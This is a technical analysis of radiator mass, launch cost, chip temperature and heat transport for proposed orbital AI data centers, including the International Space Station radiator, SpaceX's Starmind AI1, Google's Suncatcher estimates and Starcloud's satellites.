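The best evidence on radiator weight comes from the International Space Station. Each radiator that cools the equipment serving the station's solar arrays unfolds to 3.12 by 13.6 metres, weighs 740.7 kilograms and can shed up to 14 kilowatts of heat (NASA, 2021). That is 17.5 kilograms per square metre, or 53 kilograms per kilowatt.

Two separate ammonia loops run through each radiator, so if one leaks, the other still works. Each loop has a pump unit that weighs 106.7 kilograms and draws 275 watts. Including both pump units, the system weighs 68 kilograms per kilowatt. Together, the pumps draw power equal to about 4 percent of the heat the radiator can shed, and about 9 percent of the 6 kilowatts the system removes on average.

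The station's radiator is heavy per kilowatt partly because it runs cool to suit batteries. It sheds 330 watts per square metre of panel, while a radiator at 57°C could shed about 1,090 after allowing for the Earth's infrared. At 57°C, a panel with the same mass per square metre would weigh 16 kilograms per kilowatt.

Designs for orbital data centers assume much lighter construction. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including the frame, pipes and puncture protection, and uses 5 in the main example. At that figure, the radiators for a satellite with 1 megawatt of computing weigh 12.5 tonnes, and its solar panels weigh 16.9 tonnes.

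*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), by a University of Pennsylvania group, proposes computers strung along a cable in orbit. Small pumps move water from the chips through thin aluminum tubes in a radiator that measures 2 by 3 metres, sheds about 2 kilowatts and weighs about 5 kilograms. The area is ample, since a panel that size at 57°C could shed three times as much heat. But an aluminum sheet of the same area and weight would be just 0.3 millimetres thick, so the design leaves very little weight for tubes, water and protection.

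| Radiator | Square metres per kilowatt | Kilograms per square metre | Kilograms per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station (NASA) | 3.0 | 17.5 | 53 |
| 1-megawatt example (Turyshev) | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Combined solar and radiator panel (*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*) | 2.9 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Tether design (*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

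Only the Space Station's radiator has flown. The other figures are estimates, and hardware tends to get heavier between the first calculation and launch. Designing the satellites for repair by robots would add more weight. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists couplings that a robot can disconnect, extra valves, spare pumps and replaceable panels, all of which make each square metre of radiator heavier and increase the power needed for pumping.

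### How much weight Starmind leaves for radiators

SpaceX specifies 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, the first of its Starmind satellites. That is about 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt for everything on board, or 13 if the company means US tons. The satellite's peak power is 150 kilowatts, so it would weigh about 2.1 tonnes.

This is very light. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini communications satellite at 575 kilograms and about 28 kilowatts of solar power, or 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt. They estimated the power from the size of its solar panels because SpaceX had not published it. The satellite does not carry a data center's worth of chips.

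One way to estimate the radiator's mass allowance is to subtract the lightest plausible mass of everything else. The best solar panels in Turyshev's survey produce 165 watts per kilogram, or 6.1 kilograms per kilowatt. The frame, thrusters, chip mountings, shielding and other equipment add at least 7 kilograms per kilowatt in the estimate for a 100-kilowatt satellite. That leaves at most 1.2 kilograms per kilowatt for the radiator. A radiator that stays edge-on to the Sun could therefore weigh up to about 1.3 kilograms per square metre at 57°C, or 1.7 at 77°C.

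Both figures are below the bottom of Turyshev's range but above the weight in the tether design. AI1's specification could therefore be met, but only with a radiator lighter than any in that range, along with the lightest solar panels and spacecraft. At 100 watts per kilogram, the value in Turyshev's main example, solar panels would weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and the satellite would exceed its weight limit even without a radiator.

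At 150 kilowatts, the radiator would have an area of about 138 square metres. AI1 has a wingspan of 70 metres and a deployed height of 20 metres, which leaves room for the radiator and the roughly 440 square metres of solar panel. If the radiator were as heavy per square metre as the Space Station's, it would weigh 2.4 tonnes, more than the whole satellite.

SpaceX could save some area by sizing the radiator for the average load of 120 kilowatts. A 110-square-metre radiator sheds that much at 57°C. At 150 kilowatts, the same panel would warm by about 17°C, to about 74°C, and the chips would warm by at least as much. This may be partly why there are two power figures.

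Starcloud's planned 200-kilowatt satellite would weigh almost the same per kilowatt. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it would weigh about 3 tons, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. The same subtraction leaves about 2.1 kilograms per square metre for its radiator.

### What it costs to launch a radiator

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the current price of reaching low orbit at $3,600 per kilogram, based on a reusable Falcon 9, and suggest that orbital computing could become practical at $200 per kilogram. The table shows the cost of launching the radiator needed for one kilowatt at each price.

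| Radiator | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch at $3,600 per kilogram | Launch at $200 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57°C, 2 kilograms per square metre | 1.8 | $6,600 | $370 |
| 57°C, 5 kilograms per square metre | 4.6 | $16,500 | $920 |
| Turyshev's 1-megawatt example | 12.5 | $45,000 | $2,500 |
| Space Station | 53 | $190,000 | $10,600 |

According to Turyshev, the buildings, power supply and cooling of a data center on Earth, excluding the chips, cost about $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At today's launch price, launching the radiator in the 1-megawatt example would cost more than all of these combined. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost between 6 and 25 percent as much as they do.

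IBM reported that McCalip's calculator puts the five-year cost of a 1-gigawatt data center at $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on Earth. The orbital total works out to $51,000 per kilowatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's radiator alone would cost most of that, so McCalip must assume much lighter hardware, a lower launch price or both.

A company must also pay to build the satellite. Turyshev calculates that an orbital data center weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match the cost of one on Earth only if launch and construction together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At Google's target launch price, that would leave $50 to $800 per kilogram for construction. For a satellite as light per kilowatt as AI1, the combined limit would be $700 to $2,800 per kilogram, which is still less than the current price of launch alone.

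Google instead compared the cost of launch with the cost of electricity on Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues spread the cost of launching a Starlink v2 mini over its five-year life and got $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's launch price, or $810 at $200 per kilogram. American data centers spend roughly $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity. On this basis, Beals wrote that launching and operating a data center in space could cost about as much as the energy for one on Earth.

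The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and a communications satellite may need less radiator than one full of AI chips. If launch prices fell as Google forecasts, a 12.5-kilogram radiator for each kilowatt would be a moderate expense, raising Google's figure from $810 to about $1,300 per kilowatt per year, still within the range of electricity costs on Earth. At today's launch price, the same radiator would add $9,000 per kilowatt per year, which makes its weight a serious obstacle.

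### How many Starship launches Google's target needs

Press reports differ on whether reaching Google's $200 target would take 1,600 or 1,800 Starship launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give about 1,800, and their method can be checked with a short calculation.

SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled, according to Google's Suncatcher paper. The total was about 400 tonnes when the Falcon Heavy brought the price down to $1,800. At that rate, a further ninefold drop to $200 takes just under ten doublings, which brings the total to roughly 370,000 tonnes. If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, that is 1,850 launches, or about 180 a year for ten years.

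The number of launches needed depends heavily on the 20 percent rate. Google's team got rates between 18 and 24 percent when it changed the data or the starting point. With the same 400 tonnes and $1,800, it would take about 510 launches at 24 percent and about 4,300 at 18 percent.

SpaceX has put thousands of tonnes of Starlink satellites into orbit, yet the public Falcon 9 price in Turyshev's 2026 comparison is still about $3,400 per kilogram, so launching more mass doesn't automatically make launches cheaper for customers. Google's forecast depends on Starship working and on SpaceX passing the savings on.

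Google's paper makes a second estimate, based on what a Starship might cost to build and fly. Without any reuse, the cost is about $460 per kilogram. It drops to $60 or less if each part is used ten times, and to about $15 if each is used a hundred times. At ten uses per part, the price could be below $250 per kilogram even with a 75 percent profit margin. The paper also considers a case with about 70 percent fewer launches, in which the price falls to $300 per kilogram. Launching the 12.5-kilogram radiator would then cost $3,750 per kilowatt instead of $2,500.

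### What hotter chips save and what they cost

Raising a two-sided radiator's temperature from 57 to 67°C cuts its area by about 12 percent. If the radiator weighs 5 kilograms per square metre, that saves 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt. The lower mass reduces launch costs by about $2,000 per kilowatt at today's price and $110 at Google's target price.

If nothing else changes, the chips also get 10 degrees hotter. Transistors switch more slowly when they are hot, so a signal may arrive too late for the next tick of the chip's clock, causing the chip to compute with a wrong value. Engineers prevent such errors by slowing the clock or raising the voltage, but a higher voltage produces more heat. Hot transistors also leak more current while they are switched off, which adds still more heat.

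Heat also wears chips out. Engineers often estimate wear with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical and physical processes speed up with temperature. At a typical activation energy for chip wear, 0.7 electronvolts, going from 85 to 95°C nearly doubles the rate of wear. A kilowatt's worth of top AI chips costs tens of thousands of dollars, and nobody can replace them in orbit. Risking them to save $110 in launch costs would make little sense, although saving $2,000 might be worth considering.

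*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates how temperature affects an Nvidia Rubin, a 1,800-watt AI chip. The table gives the energy the chip uses per token, a word or piece of a word that a language model produces. The last column combines this with the radiator area per watt to give the radiator area needed for the same amount of AI work.

| Radiator | Chip | Radiator area as a share of solar panel area | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work |
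|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°C | 90°C | 41% | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 joules | 100 |
| 60°C | 105°C | 34% | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 joules | 107 |
| 80°C | 105°C, with better cooling | 27% | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 joules | 85 |

Raising the coolant temperature from 45 to 60°C reduces the radiator area needed per watt, but the chip uses 29 percent more energy per token. For the same work, the satellite would need a slightly larger radiator and 29 percent more solar panel area. At 80°C the radiator would be 15 percent smaller, but the satellite would still need the extra solar panel area and a cooling system that the paper calls speculative. The paper extrapolates from the chip's published performance at 45°C, and the values at other temperatures still need testing. If they are roughly right, running this chip hotter is a poor way to shrink a satellite.

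Elon Musk has been more optimistic, but he cites a chip temperature, and the radiator has to be cooler than the chip. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes a post in which he claimed that GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, "are designed to operate at" 370 K, or 97°C. A perfect two-sided radiator at that temperature would need less than half a square metre per kilowatt. With the liquid cooling in the table, however, the chip is 45 degrees hotter than the radiator, so a radiator at 97°C would mean a chip at about 142°C, far above its 105°C limit.

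Chips may also become less tolerant of heat. A comparison in Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference suggests that future generations, with smaller transistors, will have to stay below about 80°C to keep getting more computing out of each watt.

### Moving heat across a larger satellite

A 1-kilowatt satellite can have a radiator about a metre across, so heat entering at one edge travels half a metre on average. A 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 92 square metres of radiator, a square 9.6 metres on a side, and the heat travels nearly 5 metres on average. With heat pipes rated at 100 watt-metres, as in the earlier example, the small satellite needs about five pipes and the large one about 4,800.

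A pumped loop avoids this because water flowing at 2.4 litres per second can carry 100 kilowatts while warming by only 10 degrees. A pump that is 50 percent efficient, working against one atmosphere of pressure, draws about 480 watts, or half a percent of the heat it moves.

Pumping faster soon stops helping. Limiting the water's warming to 5 degrees means doubling the flow, which roughly quadruples the friction in the pipes and raises the pump's power draw about eightfold, to 3.9 kilowatts. The radiator is then 2.5 degrees warmer on average and could be about 3 percent smaller, but the extra pump power roughly cancels this saving by adding about 3 percent to the heat it must shed.

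Engineers disagree about the size at which pumps become necessary. The tether design uses them for just 2 kilowatts, while *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes cooling without pumps as plausible up to 100 kilowatts, which would save money and power. Its starting point is the Starlink v2 mini, for which it calculates 19 square metres of two-sided radiator, assuming 40 kilowatts of power and a radiator at 97°C. Photographs suggest that the real radiator is a third to half that size.

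Google's lower estimate of 28 kilowatts for the same satellite would explain part of that gap. But a communications satellite is weak evidence that AI chips can be cooled this way, because its electronics can spread their heat over a wide, flat body, while an AI chip produces hundreds of watts in a few square centimetres.

The distance heat must travel matters more than total power, so another solution is to spread out the chips. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes a satellite made of about 16,000 panels, each combining solar cells, chips and a radiator. Each panel measures 1.7 metres on a side and produces 1 kilowatt. A vapor chamber behind the solar cells, which is a flat version of a heat pipe, can carry heat about a metre. The panels would form a strip 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long and provide 16 megawatts of computing,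 without heat having to move from one panel to another.

### Why Google prefers many small satellites

Google also wants to spread its chips out, but across separate satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give three objections to a single giant data center: people or robots would have to assemble it in space, collisions would be harder to avoid, and its frame would add weight and complexity. Small satellites are also easier to cool, though they don't list this as a reason. Ten 10-kilowatt satellites together need less than a third of the heat pipe capacity of one 100-kilowatt satellite, because the heat travels a shorter distance in each.

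Small satellites also limit the damage when cooling fails. Turyshev describes a cluster of 20 computing satellites with 100 kilowatts each, which would lose 5 percent of its computing power if one satellite failed. If a single satellite carried the same 2 megawatts, a leak that disabled it would shut down all the computing.

But every satellite needs its own thrusters, pointing system and onboard computer. Turyshev's cluster also has four satellites that handle communication with the ground, and the whole group weighs about 49 kilograms per kilowatt. Using smaller satellites would require more copies of this equipment, so the best satellite size for cooling is probably smaller than the size that minimizes total weight.

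### What Starcloud's first satellite showed

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud's first satellite carries five Nvidia chips, including an H100. The H100 trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the works of Shakespeare. IBM reports that Starcloud called this the first training of a language model in space. A data center chip can train a model that small in a few minutes, so the training doesn't show that the H100 could run for hours.

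Starcloud's chips could not run continuously because a melting material absorbed their heat, but the company has not published how long they ran or how long they had to stay idle. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and 10 kilograms of a wax-like material could absorb that heat for about 48 minutes. If the satellite's outer surface could shed 170 watts, the chip could run at full power only about a quarter of the time.

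IBM also reported that Starcloud had developed light radiator panels to keep its chips from slowing down, and that data from the first satellite supported its design choices. According to Johnston, however, the large radiator is part of the second satellite, so the first flight can't have tested it.

Johnston expected to launch the second satellite in 2026. It would need about 7 square metres of radiator to shed 8 kilowatts, with the radiator at 57°C and edge-on to the Sun. The 200-kilowatt satellite planned after it would need about 180 square metres.
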